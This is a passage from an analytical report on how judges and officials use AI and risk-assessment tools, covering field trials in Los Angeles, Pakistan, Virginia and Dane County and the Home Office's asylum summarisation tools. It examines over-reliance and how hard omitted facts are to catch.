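Fewer false alarms help creditors and save the court's time, but an absent defendant depends on somebody catching the real defects. There is less evidence on whether the tool helps with that, because there were few defects to catch. Students alone rejected 8 of the 11 cases with defects serious enough to block a judgment, and students with the tool rejected 9. The tool helped most clearly when the creditor requested more than the original complaint allowed. Students alone caught 11 of 18 such errors, and students with the tool caught 17.

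Worledge and colleagues report that students caught most of the tool's mistakes. But averaged over the seven requirements, students with the tool were right about 94 per cent of the time and the tool alone about 93 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. By a rough calculation from the table, the tool made about 104 mistakes in 1,428 recommendations, and the students who used it made about 90. If the students corrected more than half of the tool's mistakes, they must also have rejected around 40 or more correct recommendations.

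The students also accepted some wrong recommendations in cases that unaided students had judged correctly. There were only a few such cases for each requirement, but they occurred across the requirements, even though the students had the quotations to check. Because the comparison is between different students, the assisted students may have made some of these errors anyway.

The trial is good evidence that such a tool can help people check files, but it may not predict how court staff would use it. The students were new to the work and had more than twice as much time per case as the court's attorneys. The unaided students also had a checklist, which is not standard at the court and may have improved their accuracy. The trial also lasted only four hours. Over months, staff might stop opening the quotations, or learn which recommendations to distrust. Worledge and colleagues are planning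 a year-long study with the court that could show which happens.

### Why a date is easier to check than credibility

The tool saved the most time on requirements where students had to search many pages for a particular fact, such as the date of a debtor's last payment. Finding that date can take minutes, but a reviewer can check it in seconds once the tool has found it. Tracing who had owned a debt took more reasoning, and the gains in speed and accuracy there were not statistically significant. Both groups caught only three of the six defects of that kind, though six is too few to support a firm conclusion.

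Mariam's transcript doesn't state whether she is credible, so a draft refusing her claim and a draft granting it could both quote the transcript accurately. Checking the quotations shows that the evidence in each draft is real, but not which draft gives it proper weight.

Daniel's culpability raises the same problem. The file may show what he and his accomplice each did during the burglary, and a tool could find those passages. After reading them, the judge has to decide how much blame Daniel deserves and how far caring for his mother should reduce his sentence.

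This also makes drafts harder to test. Even in the debt cases, any two research assistants initially agreed on the payment date requirement only 88 per cent of the time, and the researchers settled disagreements by majority vote. A majority vote is a reasonable way to settle a date, but it would not make one view of Daniel's sentence correct.

Courts also cannot assume that the tool's lack of measured bias would carry over to credibility assessments. When Worledge and colleagues changed defendants' names to suggest different races and genders, the tool's accuracy varied by less than one percentage point. They think this is probably because the requirements are factual, unlike tasks where a model gives subjective opinions. Assessing Mariam's credibility is much closer to giving a subjective opinion.

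A checklist could still help with parts of an asylum file. If a tool had to search Mariam's transcript for any contact with the authorities after her release, it would have a good chance of finding the visit. But someone has to think of that question first, and the decisive detail in an asylum claim may be one that nobody anticipated, whereas Californian law lists what a debt buyer must prove.

### Practising judges in Pakistan

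One way to study AI in judging is to give a language model and human judges the same case. *Pakistani Judges Give Their Verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026) mentions a single case study in which Eric Posner, an American law professor, and his co-author Saran made this comparison. Such research can show whether a model decides as judges do, at least in that case, but not whether a judge who read the model's draft would notice its errors. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that a tool may outperform judges when it works alone and still fail to improve their decisions when it advises them.

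Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, studied judges who actually had a tool to use. With Pakistan's judiciary, they built JudgeGPT, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. For each question, it searches about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes and gives the model the ten most relevant passages. The trial included 1,559 trial judges, about half of those in the country, all of whom had volunteered. The researchers randomly divided them into three groups:

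- 1,197 received JudgeGPT and six lectures on how to use it in their work;
- 180 received JudgeGPT and a general course on law and technology;
- 182 received only the general course.

The lectures increased use. Over the study period, judges who attended them sent about 212 more prompts each than judges without access. Judges who had JudgeGPT but took only the general course sent about 25 more each than judges without access.

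Mehmood and colleagues estimate that courts with a typical share of trained judges resolved 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3 per cent. David Autor, an MIT economist who was not an author, considered the result credible but not overwhelming, according to *Pakistani Judges Give Their Verdict on JudgeGPT*.

That estimate is less certain than the size of the trial suggests. Court records do not show how many cases each judge resolved, so the researchers compared whole districts. Chance determined which volunteers received the tool first, but a district's share of trained judges also depended on how many had volunteered. Districts with keener judges may have been improving anyway, although the researchers found little sign that trends differed between districts before the trial, which makes this explanation less likely.

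The trial's analysis plan, *Courts of Tomorrow* (2024), initially assigned 487 judges to receive JudgeGPT and a control group of 492 to wait until September 2024. Many judges in the control group therefore had the tool for the last months of the year in which the researchers measured the increase.

The effect is also surprisingly large. In a typical district, only about a fifth of the judges belonged to the first trained group. If they alone produced the 6.3 per cent increase, each must have resolved nearly a third more cases than before.

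Resolving more cases is an improvement only if the decisions are as good. Appeals fell by less than 1 per cent, but these were appeals within the trial courts, and it may take years to learn how often higher courts reverse the decisions. A litigant who doesn't know that the judge's draft left something out may also have no reason to appeal.

Mehmood and colleagues also compared judgments the same judges wrote before and after the training. A language model picked the later judgment as better in about 59 per cent of comparisons for judges who had JudgeGPT and the lectures, and in 42 per cent for the control group. This result was only marginally significant. Two Pakistani lawyers checked a sample, and their combined view matched the model's choice 71 per cent of the time, about as often as the two agreed with each other.

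The measure covers clarity, presentation of the facts, legal reasoning and overall legal quality. But comparing two judgments does not reveal whether either omitted something important from the case file.

The chat logs are the study's best evidence of how advisory the tool was. Judges used nearly 60 per cent of their prompts to ask for information, such as an explanation of a legal rule. In about a fifth, the judge seemed to have already decided the point and asked JudgeGPT to write or edit the text. In roughly another fifth, judges left more of the substance to the tool, asking it what the right decision was, or asking for reasoning or whole orders while giving little input of their own.

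These are shares of prompts, not of cases, so they do not show how many judgments began this way. They also do not show what the judges did with the answers, such as whether a judge who asked for a complete order rewrote it or signed it after five minutes. The researchers did not measure how often judges accepted incorrect text.

Attending the lectures led judges to use JudgeGPT more for improving text and summarising, and less for open-ended legal questions. The course had warned them that the model was especially likely to invent things when answering such questions. It had presented summarising as a low-risk use, but Mariam lost her claim because of a summary that contained no invented facts.

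## Field studies of sentencing and bail tools in use

Researchers know more about how judges respond to the older risk tools in American courts than to JudgeGPT. These tools make a recommendation that researchers can compare with the judge's decision, and court records later show whether the people judges released reoffended or missed a hearing.

### Virginia's low-risk box

Virginia abolished parole in 1994 and lengthened sentences for violent offenders. To free prison space, it aimed to keep a quarter of its nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison, and its sentencing commission designed a risk score to identify the quarter least likely to reoffend. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) examines how courts used the score after the whole state adopted it in July 2002.

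After a conviction for a drug, theft or fraud offence, a probation officer or prosecutor added up points for the offender's age, sex, employment, marital status and criminal record. Being under 30 added 13 points, while five or more earlier terms in jail or prison added only 9. If the total fell below a cutoff, they ticked "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" on the front of the judge's worksheet. The alternative, called diversion, was probation or, for someone who would otherwise have gone to prison, possibly a short jail term. The score did not cover anyone with a violent conviction.

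Judges could ignore the tick without explaining why. They had to give written reasons for any sentence outside the state's guidelines, but the tick only added diversion to the guidelines, so the ordinary sentence still fell within them.

Judges diverted 44 per cent of the people with a tick. Many of these people might have avoided prison anyway, so Stevenson and Doleac measured the effect of the tick by comparing offenders whose scores were just above or just below the cutoff. The two groups were alike in age, recent record and recommended sentence, but only one had the tick. People who narrowly missed it were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 per cent longer.

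Simply comparing everyone with a tick to everyone without one would have suggested a much larger effect. Judges diverted 44 per cent of the people with a tick and only 16 per cent of those without, a gap of 28 points. *Risk Assessment as Policy*, a later article, gives different rates for the same research, 43 per cent with a tick and 27 per cent without, but that is still a gap of 16 points. Most of either gap probably reflects differences between the offenders, although the comparison is rough because diversion could include some time in jail.

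### How Virginia's judges departed from the score

The tool did not reduce the use of prison overall. Compared with offenders it did not cover, those it covered were no less likely to go to jail or prison after 2002, and their sentences were no shorter. The commission had introduced the tool only to make sentences more lenient, but courts seem to have treated a missing tick as a warning. Sentences fell by about 7 per cent for the fifth of offenders with the lowest predicted scores and rose by about 10 per cent for the fifth with the highest.

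Reoffending did not clearly fall either. In the main analysis, new convictions within three years rose by about one percentage point, and most other measures did not change significantly. Stevenson and Doleac attribute this partly to judges having aims other than preventing crime. Among people with the same score and the same recommended sentence, judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert those under 23, even though young people reoffend more. Courts have long considered young offenders less blameworthy, a factor that predictions of reoffending do not measure.

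After courts adopted the score, the chance of incarceration for people under 23 rose by 4 percentage points relative to older offenders. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that it would have risen by 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. Anyone who thinks youth should reduce a sentence would count many of the judges' overrides as good decisions, even though they made the tool less effective at preventing crime.

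Other departures are harder to defend. Among people without a tick, judges were about 3 points less likely to divert Black defendants than white defendants with the same score and recommended sentence. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that racial gaps in sentencing grew statewide, but the gaps did grow in the courts that responded most to the score.

Stevenson and Doleac also tested whether judges rejected recommendations because they spotted a risk the tool missed. They built a second risk measure from the court records and found that it did not predict which recommendations judges would reject. But such a measure cannot capture facts missing from the records, such as Daniel's move away from his accomplice.

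The tick had its greatest effect in the first two years. After that, the difference at the cutoff was usually too small to distinguish from zero. Judges also diverted a smaller share of people with a tick, down from 45–50 per cent in the early years to 35–40 per cent by 2017. They may have found the score unhelpful or forgotten their training. One judge, speaking to other researchers, compared using the score to going to psychics. In a survey that Stevenson and Doleac cite, only half of Virginia's judges said they always or almost always considered the score.

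Most convictions followed guilty pleas, and prosecutors who could see the score often negotiated the sentence. The figures therefore describe how courts used the tool, which may differ from how a judge alone would have used it. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) again found no detectable gain in public safety or reduction in incarceration.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

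Stevenson and Doleac had to assume, to measure how Virginia's tool affected prison numbers and reoffending, that trends would otherwise have been similar for offenders it covered and those it did not. A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, did not need this assumption because the judge was shown the score in randomly chosen cases. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) write in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* that they believe it was the first randomised trial of a risk score's effect on judges in real criminal cases.

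The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses a person's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A formula then turns the three scores into a recommendation. At the first hearing after an arrest, the judge chooses between a signature bond (a written promise to return to court) and cash bail (money the person must deposit to get out of jail). Court staff calculated the PSA in every case but gave it to the judge only when the case number was even. In all cases the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident and could hear from the lawyers.

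*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) presents interim results from 1,891 cases. It reports how often the judge's decision matched the tool's recommendation, including in cases where the judge never saw the recommendation.

| Tool's recommendation | Judge agreed without seeing it | Judge agreed after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 510 of 599 (85%) | 543 of 613 (89%) |
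| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| All cases | 659 of 943 (70%) | 716 of 948 (76%) |

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges who saw the recommendations followed them 70 per cent of the time. In the table, however, 70 per cent is the rate of agreement when the judge had not seen them. Agreement at that level is therefore no evidence of deference to the tool. The rate rose from 69.9 to 75.5 per cent when the judge did see the recommendation, and this increase of 5.6 percentage points is a better measure of the tool's influence.

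As in Virginia, the tool changed who received the harsher decision more than it changed how many people received it. The judge imposed cash bail in about a quarter of cases with or without the PSA.

### Counting mistakes that nobody can see

Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested whether the PSA helped the judge make fewer mistakes. They counted two kinds. The judge could give a signature bond to someone who then missed court or committed a crime, or could demand cash from someone who would have behaved on a signature bond. Researchers cannot observe the second kind directly, because they never learn what that person would have done on a signature bond. They could still work out how the number of such mistakes changed:

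1. Chance decided which cases came with a PSA, so both groups should contain about the same share of people who would behave on a signature bond.
2. The judge either gives each of these people a signature bond or wrongly demands cash.
3. If the judge gives signature bonds to a larger share of them when the PSA is available, the share from whom the judge wrongly demands cash must fall by the same amount.

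In the study by Imai and colleagues, the judge gave signature bonds in 705 of 943 cases without the PSA. The person committed no recorded new crime in 494 of these (52.4 per cent of all cases) and did commit one in 211 (22.4 per cent). With the PSA, the figures were 503 of 948 cases (53.1 per cent) and 202 (21.3 per cent). The share of cases in which the judge gave a signature bond to someone who then committed a crime therefore fell by about 1.1 points, and the share in which the judge refused one to someone who would not have committed a crime fell by about 0.7.

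The combined improvement is a little under 2 points, which could easily be chance. The same calculation for missed court dates gives slightly more mistakes with the PSA. Ben-Michael and colleagues used a more refined method and slightly updated data, and found no significant change in errors for missed court dates, new crimes or violent crimes.

Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that the judge would have done worse by always following the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), requiring cash bail from substantially more people who would have behaved without it. They also found that replacing the judge with a large language model would have made decisions less accurate. However, seeing the PSA did not make the judge better at recognising which of its recommendations to reject.

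Imai and colleagues found hints that the PSA made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores. The PSA had little effect on racial differences in the judge's decisions.

The trial's main weakness is that its results may reflect the individual judge as much as the tool. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, note that only one judge took part in the study that Imai and colleagues analysed, and question whether the cases were independent of each other. A judge who sees a score in only half of cases might ignore it to treat everyone alike, or might learn from it and apply the lesson in cases without a score. Either response would make the measured effect smaller than the effect of showing the score every time. But a judge who saw high-risk warnings in every case might grow tired of them and respond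 less.

Dane County has since made it possible to study this. The county announced that it would print the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from January 2020, according to *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019). The researchers later summarised their final report for the county in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), so the interim figures are not the trial's final results.

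### Which overrides improve decisions

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied how judges overrode an algorithm's bail advice in a court system that assigned cases to judges at random. By Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's account of the study, some of the 62 judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it, while others did worse.

The researchers then searched the case reports for details the algorithm had not used. The better judges were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. The worse judges were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, although this was a weak predictor of misconduct. In Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's terms, the better judges seem to have made good use of U, the information the tool lacks, while the worse judges responded to noise.

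The sample is small, but the result implies that courts trying to change the overall override rate will affect good and bad overrides alike. They need to know which facts prompt judges to depart from the tool, and whether those facts predict anything.

### What the bail simulation assumes

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues produced the most optimistic estimates of what risk tools could achieve, in a bail simulation that Green cites. They trained a program to predict misconduct before trial, mainly missed court dates, and calculated what would have happened if it had decided whom to jail.

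To do this, they had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Courts in the study assigned cases at random to judges who differed in strictness, so defendants whom lenient judges released could stand in for similar defendants whom strict judges jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues tried several assumptions about defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed. The law also required these judges to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest, so a bad prediction was easier to interpret as a mistake.

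Judges released people with a 75 per cent risk almost as often as people with a 48 per cent risk. They seemed to give too much weight to the current charge, releasing some high-risk people because that charge was minor. In the simulation, the program could cut misconduct by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9 per cent without more misconduct. It could do this while reducing racial disparities.

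These figures describe a court that follows the program. Virginia's judges could ignore their state's score, and no comparable gains appeared. In the Dane County trial, the PSA alone would have been less accurate than the judge, which is also a reason for caution about having judges follow a program. That result is compatible with the figures above because Kleinberg and colleagues built a more complex program than the PSA and tested it on different cases.

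### The average effect across 22 studies

Viljoen and colleagues combined 22 observational studies of risk tools in a meta-analysis. After courts adopted the tools, the odds of incarceration were 0.63 times their previous level, and the odds of reoffending were 0.85 times. The drop in incarceration would be substantial if it were real, since a court that had jailed 50 of every 100 people would then jail about 39. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, however, call both reductions small.

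But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and Viljoen and colleagues rated the overall strength of the evidence as low. One likely problem is that governments often introduce risk tools as part of wider efforts to reduce imprisonment, so researchers may credit the tool with a fall caused by new probation places or a change in policy. The Virginia and Dane County studies deal with this better, and neither found a fall in the overall use of the harsher decision for the people those tools were mainly meant to help.

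### Do these studies rule out over-reliance?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence "does not suggest over-reliance". They cite the frequent overrides, the lack of any effect on errors in Dane County, and the declining influence of Virginia's score. They think this should ease lawyers' fears of automation bias, but they also want more studies of how judges' behaviour changes over time.

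The evidence shows that many American judges do not simply approve risk scores. But a stable error rate does not rule out over-reliance, because the PSA could have led the Dane County judge to correct some mistakes and make as many new ones, much as the program in Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' experiment both helped and misled participants.

Frequent overrides can also leave some groups less protected than others. The economist Albright found that judges overrode lenient bail recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with identical scores. This widened the racial gap in lenient bail among defendants with the same score.

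Albright's results also suggest that recommendations can influence judges who do not trust the prediction. Lenient recommendations raised the use of lenient bail by 50 per cent, and Albright attributes this partly to the "cover" they gave judges. If a person released on a tool's advice commits a crime, the judge can point to the advice.

A separate tool for sex offenders in Virginia may have had the same effect. It raised the top of the guideline range for people with high scores and did not encourage leniency for anyone else. Yet Stevenson and Doleac estimate that sentences for rape fell by about 24 per cent overall. Several judges told them that a low score made a lenient sentence easier to defend. A judge can follow a tool for this reason without thinking it is accurate, so this is not automation bias. But the recommendation still changes the sentence for a reason that has little to do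 with the offender.

Officials with less independence than judges may defer more to these tools. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the American agency that detains people facing deportation, has used a tool that recommends whether to detain them. *Risk Assessment as Policy* reports that ICE officers almost never overrode it to release someone, and suggests that they may have lacked the independence to do so. An agency whose officers defer to a tool in this way could change its detention policy by adjusting the tool, without announcing the change. Mariam's caseworker is closer in independence to an ICE officer than to a Virginia judge, because caseworkers work for the Home Secretary's department and follow its instructions.

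Judges' resistance may also depend on the kind of tool. Interview research summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute attributes much of the wide variation in how judges follow risk scores to the organisations they work in. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) points out that a score that misrepresents someone's risk can damage the legitimacy of the judge who uses it. Judges might feel less need to distance themselves from a well-written summary, because it looks like ordinary staff work.

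Summaries are also harder to override than scores. Daniel's judge can see a high score and disagree with it, but Mariam's caseworker saw nothing to disagree with in a summary that omitted the visit. Even someone who rejected half of all machine recommendations could miss that omission.

### Sentencing and drafting tools in Malaysia, Taiwan and China

Some courts in Asia have built tools that come closer to deciding a sentence or writing a judgment. In 2020 the courts of Sabah and Sarawak, two Malaysian states, began using a program that uses earlier cases to suggest sentences for drug possession and rape. The suggestions do not bind the court, but a defence lawyer objected to the program in one of the first cases. A proposed prison term is the kind of number that anchored judges in Englich's experiments, whereas the PSA proposed only a type of bail.

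The Judicial Yuan, which administers Taiwan's courts, announced in 2023 that it was developing software to draft judgments in routine cases of drink-driving and helping fraudsters. Judges would remain responsible for the decision and the final text. Judicial reform campaigners objected to the plan. Because these cases follow standard patterns, legal errors should be easier to spot, but a draft based on the prosecution's account of the facts could still leave out something in the defendant's favour.

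China's Supreme People's Court said in 2022 that courts may use AI output only for reference and that AI may not replace the judge. Chinese courts have nevertheless used AI extensively, including for the draft judgments that Ferrari and colleagues describe. Some have also used software that warns when a proposed judgment departs from those in similar cases. Such a warning could catch an arbitrary sentence, but it could also discourage a judge from departing from the usual result in an unusual case.

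All three court systems officially treat the output as advisory, as Virginia and Dane County do, but the American studies cannot establish whether it is advisory in practice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's evidence comes overwhelmingly from the United States, and they excluded tools that generate documents. An independent evaluation could withhold the output in a random half of cases, as the Dane County study did. For drafting tools, the evaluators would also need to compare each draft with the full file, because a judge might agree with a draft that omits something the judge also missed.

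### Why laboratory and field results differ

In the 2019 experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, seeing a program's predictions raised online workers' agreement with it by 5.6 points, from 71.7 to 77.3 per cent. The increase among judges in Dane County was also 5.6 points. The exact match is a coincidence, since the true figure for Dane County could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 10 points. But the results give little support to the idea that online workers are far more suggestible than judges.

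The results differ more on whether people would do better by following the tool. The online workers in Green and Chen's experiment would have made fewer false alarms by copying the risk score, whereas the judge in Dane County would have made more by copying the PSA. One likely reason is that the workers saw only a short profile, while the judge also had the police account and sometimes heard about the defendant's job and family. Different tools and different ways of counting errors may also have contributed.

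Experimenters also ask people to predict reoffending, whereas courts have other aims. A Virginia judge who diverts a 20-year-old with a high risk score may agree with the prediction and still think prison would be unjust. In an experiment that rewarded accurate predictions, that decision would count as a mistake.

Time may explain some of the difference too. An online worker uses a tool for an hour at most and cannot learn much about its weaknesses. Virginia's judges used theirs for years, and it influenced their decisions less over time. This is encouraging for tools whose failures judges hear about, for example when a supposedly low-risk offender returns to court. A caseworker who refuses Mariam because of an incomplete summary may never learn what happened to her, and so would have no reason to trust the next summary less.

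The strong anchoring in Englich's experiments is compatible with the weak effects in Dane County, because Englich's judges saw a proposed sentence. The closest field evidence comes from Virginia's sex offender tool. People who scored just above its first cutoff had the top of their guideline range raised by half and received sentences about 34 per cent longer than people just below it. Anchoring may have contributed, but the higher range also allowed judges to impose longer sentences without giving written reasons, so the study cannot separate the two explanations.

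## Records of AI tools used in asylum decisions and appeals

Mariam's summary is a made-up example, but Home Office caseworkers in Britain now receive machine summaries of real asylum interviews. The evidence about these summaries is much weaker than evidence from a randomised trial like the one in Dane County. It comes from the department's own evaluation, ministers' answers to Parliament, replies to freedom of information requests, an inspector's report, and investigations by Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation that wants the tools suspended.

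### What the two tools do

The Asylum Case Summarisation tool condenses the transcript of a claimant's interview, which can run to 50 pages or more. The Asylum Policy Search tool finds and summarises the Home Office's notes on the country concerned in response to a caseworker's question. Both run on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, through a Microsoft cloud service, according to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*.

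The Home Office calls both its search tool and its summarising tool aids to the caseworker. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) explains that staff cannot decide a claim with the search tool alone and need to open the full country note, which the tool's references help them do. The summarising tool gave no references in the pilot because its designers wanted to keep it technically simple. A caseworker who doubted a sentence in a summary had to search the transcript for the source passage, whereas the students who tested the Los Angeles debt tool could open each quotation on its original page.

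An omission by one tool can also make the other's results less useful. If Mariam's caseworker has read only a summary that leaves out the visit to Mariam's sister's house, she will probably ask the search tool how the police treat people they have released without charge. She has no reason to ask about people whom officers come looking for after releasing them. The answer could be accurate but not apply to Mariam's situation.

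Machine-generated text may soon enter asylum cases at other points. *Asylum* (Norris, 2025), a written answer from the minister then responsible, disclosed that the Home Office was working on an assistant for writing asylum letters. The Home Office is also introducing software to transcribe interviews, but has published little about how it works. A claim could then pass through a machine transcript, a machine summary and a machine-written refusal, and an error in the transcript would look better supported at each later stage.

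### The 2024 pilots

The Home Office tried each tool in two decision-making units, which it chose because they were available. It compared staff who had the tool with staff who did not, but does not report how it assigned them to these groups.

| | Interview summaries | Country policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | May–June and September–October 2024 | October–December 2024 |
| Staff with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
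| Staff without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Survey replies analysed | 26 | 39 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Would go on using it | 65% | 54% |

Staff recorded the details of their own cases, so the accuracy of the reported time savings depends on the accuracy of those records. Summaries saved 23 minutes, or 32 per cent, which implies that reviewing a transcript took about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one. The search tool saved caseworkers about 12 minutes before the interview and 25 when writing the decision.

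The survey percentages represent very few people. The Home Office reports that 23 per cent of users were not fully confident in the summaries, which is six people if the figure comes from the 26 survey replies, as seems likely. Only 42 per cent, or 11 people, thought the summary gave them the right amount of information. Context's *AI will help make 'life-or-death' calls in rammed UK asylum system* reported this as less than half receiving "the correct information", which is a different and more alarming claim.

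Of the respondents asked about the search tool, 79 per cent were confident that it represented the country notes correctly, and 5 per cent (two people) were not confident in its accuracy. The evaluation includes no measured error rate. Users' confidence is a poor substitute for one, because someone who reads only the summary of a country note is unlikely to notice its errors.

### Why the claim about decision quality is weak

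The Home Office concluded that the summarising tool "did not impact on decision quality". Reviewers used Calibre, the department's system for scoring casework, to check a sample of decisions from both groups. Similar proportions passed, and the reviewers did not blame the tool for any of the failures.

In the Home Office pilot, technical specialists reviewed every AI summary before caseworkers used it and removed the 9 per cent they judged inaccurate or incomplete. Caseworkers handled those claims in the usual way. The pilot tested only what happens when staff use summaries that a specialist has already approved. If bad summaries lead to bad decisions, the pilot excluded most of the cases in which the tool could have done harm.

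Checking each summary and withholding the faulty ones was the right way to protect claimants during the pilot, but it makes the results a poor guide to ordinary use. Open Rights Group found no such check after the rollout. If the tool still goes wrong 9 per cent of the time, the pilot would have withheld about one in eleven of the summaries caseworkers now receive. The 23-minute figure also covers only the caseworker's time, not the time specialists spent checking.

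In any case, the sample was too small to detect a modest decline in quality. The borders inspector, Tuckett (2026), calculated in *An inspection of asylum casework* that 54 per cent of the asylum decisions sampled in the year to October 2025 were satisfactory. If roughly the same share normally passed in the pilot, chance alone could have produced a difference of about 11 percentage points in either direction between the 334 decisions made with the tool and the 95 made without it, even if the reviewers had checked them all. They checked only some, so the true margin was wider, and a real fall of seven or eight points could easily have gone unnoticed.

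The Home Office also asked caseworkers whether they had come to rely too much on the summaries. None of those interviewed thought the summary had influenced their decisions, or could. Most of the junior lawyers who threw dice in Englich's experiment also thought the number they rolled was irrelevant, but it still changed the sentences they gave. Ministers have been less categorical than the caseworkers. Norris (2026), in *Asylum*, another written answer, described AI as giving caseworkers "insightful information that further informs outcomes", which means an error in a summary could affect the outcome too.

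The time saving suggests that some caseworkers read less. In *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, Illingworth (2026) points out that ministers claim both that the tool saves 23 minutes per transcript and that caseworkers still read every document. The time saved is time spent reviewing transcripts, so he concludes that the tool saves time only to the extent that caseworkers read the summary instead of the transcript.

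That conclusion is plausible but slightly overstated. Some users described the summary as a refresher, and a caseworker who knows the outline of a claim may read the transcript faster without skipping anything. Many caseworkers have also heard the evidence themselves. In the inspector's survey, 73 per cent of caseworkers said their unit always or often used an "interview-decide" model, in which the person who conducts the interview also decides the claim. A caseworker who interviewed Mariam might remember the visit, but a colleague who took over the file could learn of it only from the transcript.

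### From pilot to full use

All asylum caseworkers had the search tool by July 2025, and the summarising tool followed in April 2026. Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July 2026. According to Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, 22 per cent failed an initial assessment, and 30 of the 56 that went to a second stage failed again. Illingworth, quoting a Home Office reply to a freedom of information request, gives the initial results as 139 passes and 45 failures. The remaining 19 presumably include summaries that reviewers flagged but did not fail.

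If the Home Office picked the 203 summaries at random, the true initial failure rate is probably between about 17 and 28 per cent. But nearly half of the summaries that reached the second stage passed it, so the specialists seem to disagree about what is acceptable. Counting only the 30 that failed the second stage gives a failure rate of 15 per cent, with a range of about 11 to 20 per cent. Open Rights Group reports both rates and calls them significantly higher than the pilot's 9 per cent. They are higher, but the specialists may have applied different standards in 2024 and 2026, so the figures do not show that the tool has become worse.

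Open Rights Group also states that these checks covered just 0.3 per cent of the summaries. This figure is less certain because the Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries it produced. The calculation uses an estimate of about 70,000, based on an average of 17,515 cases a month. That seems high, given that only 62,171 cases were waiting for a first decision at the end of September 2025. If the tool had produced a third as many summaries, the specialists would have checked nearly 1 per cent. At either rate, almost every faulty summary would have reached a caseworker without a specialist seeing it.

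The search tool now receives less scrutiny. In *Asylum*, a written answer from before the summarising tool's rollout, the Home Office promised that specialists would keep testing the search tool and that the department would log every question for auditing. The minister Anna Turley confirmed that the testing had stopped by August 2026. The log could still be valuable if somebody checked it. It could show, for example, that Mariam's caseworker never asked the search tool about people whom the police seek after releasing them.

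Caseworkers can report problems by email. Illingworth found that they sent seven reports about summaries in four months. If even 15 per cent of summaries were unfit for use, caseworkers must have noticed very few of the faults or reported very few of those they noticed.

The Home Office's published statistics do not clearly show the promised gain in speed. Open Rights Group calculated that monthly initial decisions since April 2026 were about 42 per cent lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision had risen by 29 per cent. These figures do not show that the tools slowed decisions, because the queue has shrunk and the remaining cases may be harder. But the department would need a better comparison to show that the minutes saved in the pilot have led to faster decisions.

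### How officials define a failed summary

The Home Office told a freedom of information requester that a summary fails if specialists judge that it is not useful for giving the caseworker an initial grasp of the case, or if they score it 2 or below for consistency, meaning its factual agreement with the interview. Illingworth reports that the marking form has five criteria in all. One of the others is relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score cannot make a summary fail.

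Mariam's summary would probably pass under these rules. Every sentence agrees with the transcript, and the summary makes clear what her claim is about. A specialist who noticed the missing visit could mark it down for relevance, and it would still count towards the 139 passes. A strict reviewer might decide that a summary without the visit is useless even for an initial grasp of the case, but the published definition doesn't require this.

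The failure rate therefore leaves out at least some of the errors that caseworkers would find hardest to detect. In the pilot, by contrast, specialists could reject a summary for missing information. If the department published the relevance scores for the 203 summaries, readers could see how often the tool omits something important.

### Notice, correction and equality

In March 2026 three barristers, whom the Electronic Immigration Network names as Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson, published a legal opinion on the two tools. They wrote Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026) for a client that opposes the tools, so it is closer to one side's argument than to a ruling. Its main argument is nevertheless conventional public law:

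1. A caseworker must consider every fact that matters to the claim. The Court of Appeal said in 2000 that asylum decision-makers must "take everything material into account".
2. Both tools write new text, which may leave out such a fact.
3. A caseworker who relies on that text at the expense of the original may therefore decide without considering something the law requires.
4. A court could then find the decision unlawful.

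The government responds to the third step by saying that trained caseworkers make the decisions and are supposed to read all the evidence. If they do, the summary's omissions matter much less, though the summary may still affect which parts of the transcript seem important. The dispute is therefore largely about what caseworkers do in practice. Illingworth reports that the minister pointed to a monthly quality check on whether they read the evidence, but that this check does not examine the summary. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026) adds that staff have no duty to compare the tools' output with the original.

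The barristers also think that not telling claimants about the tools is probably unlawful. In their view, fairness requires the Home Office to tell claimants that it is using AI, explain how, and give them the summary. Turley has confirmed that claimants "are not specifically told". The department has pointed out that it has never given claimants details of its internal tools or processes, and that AI has not changed this.

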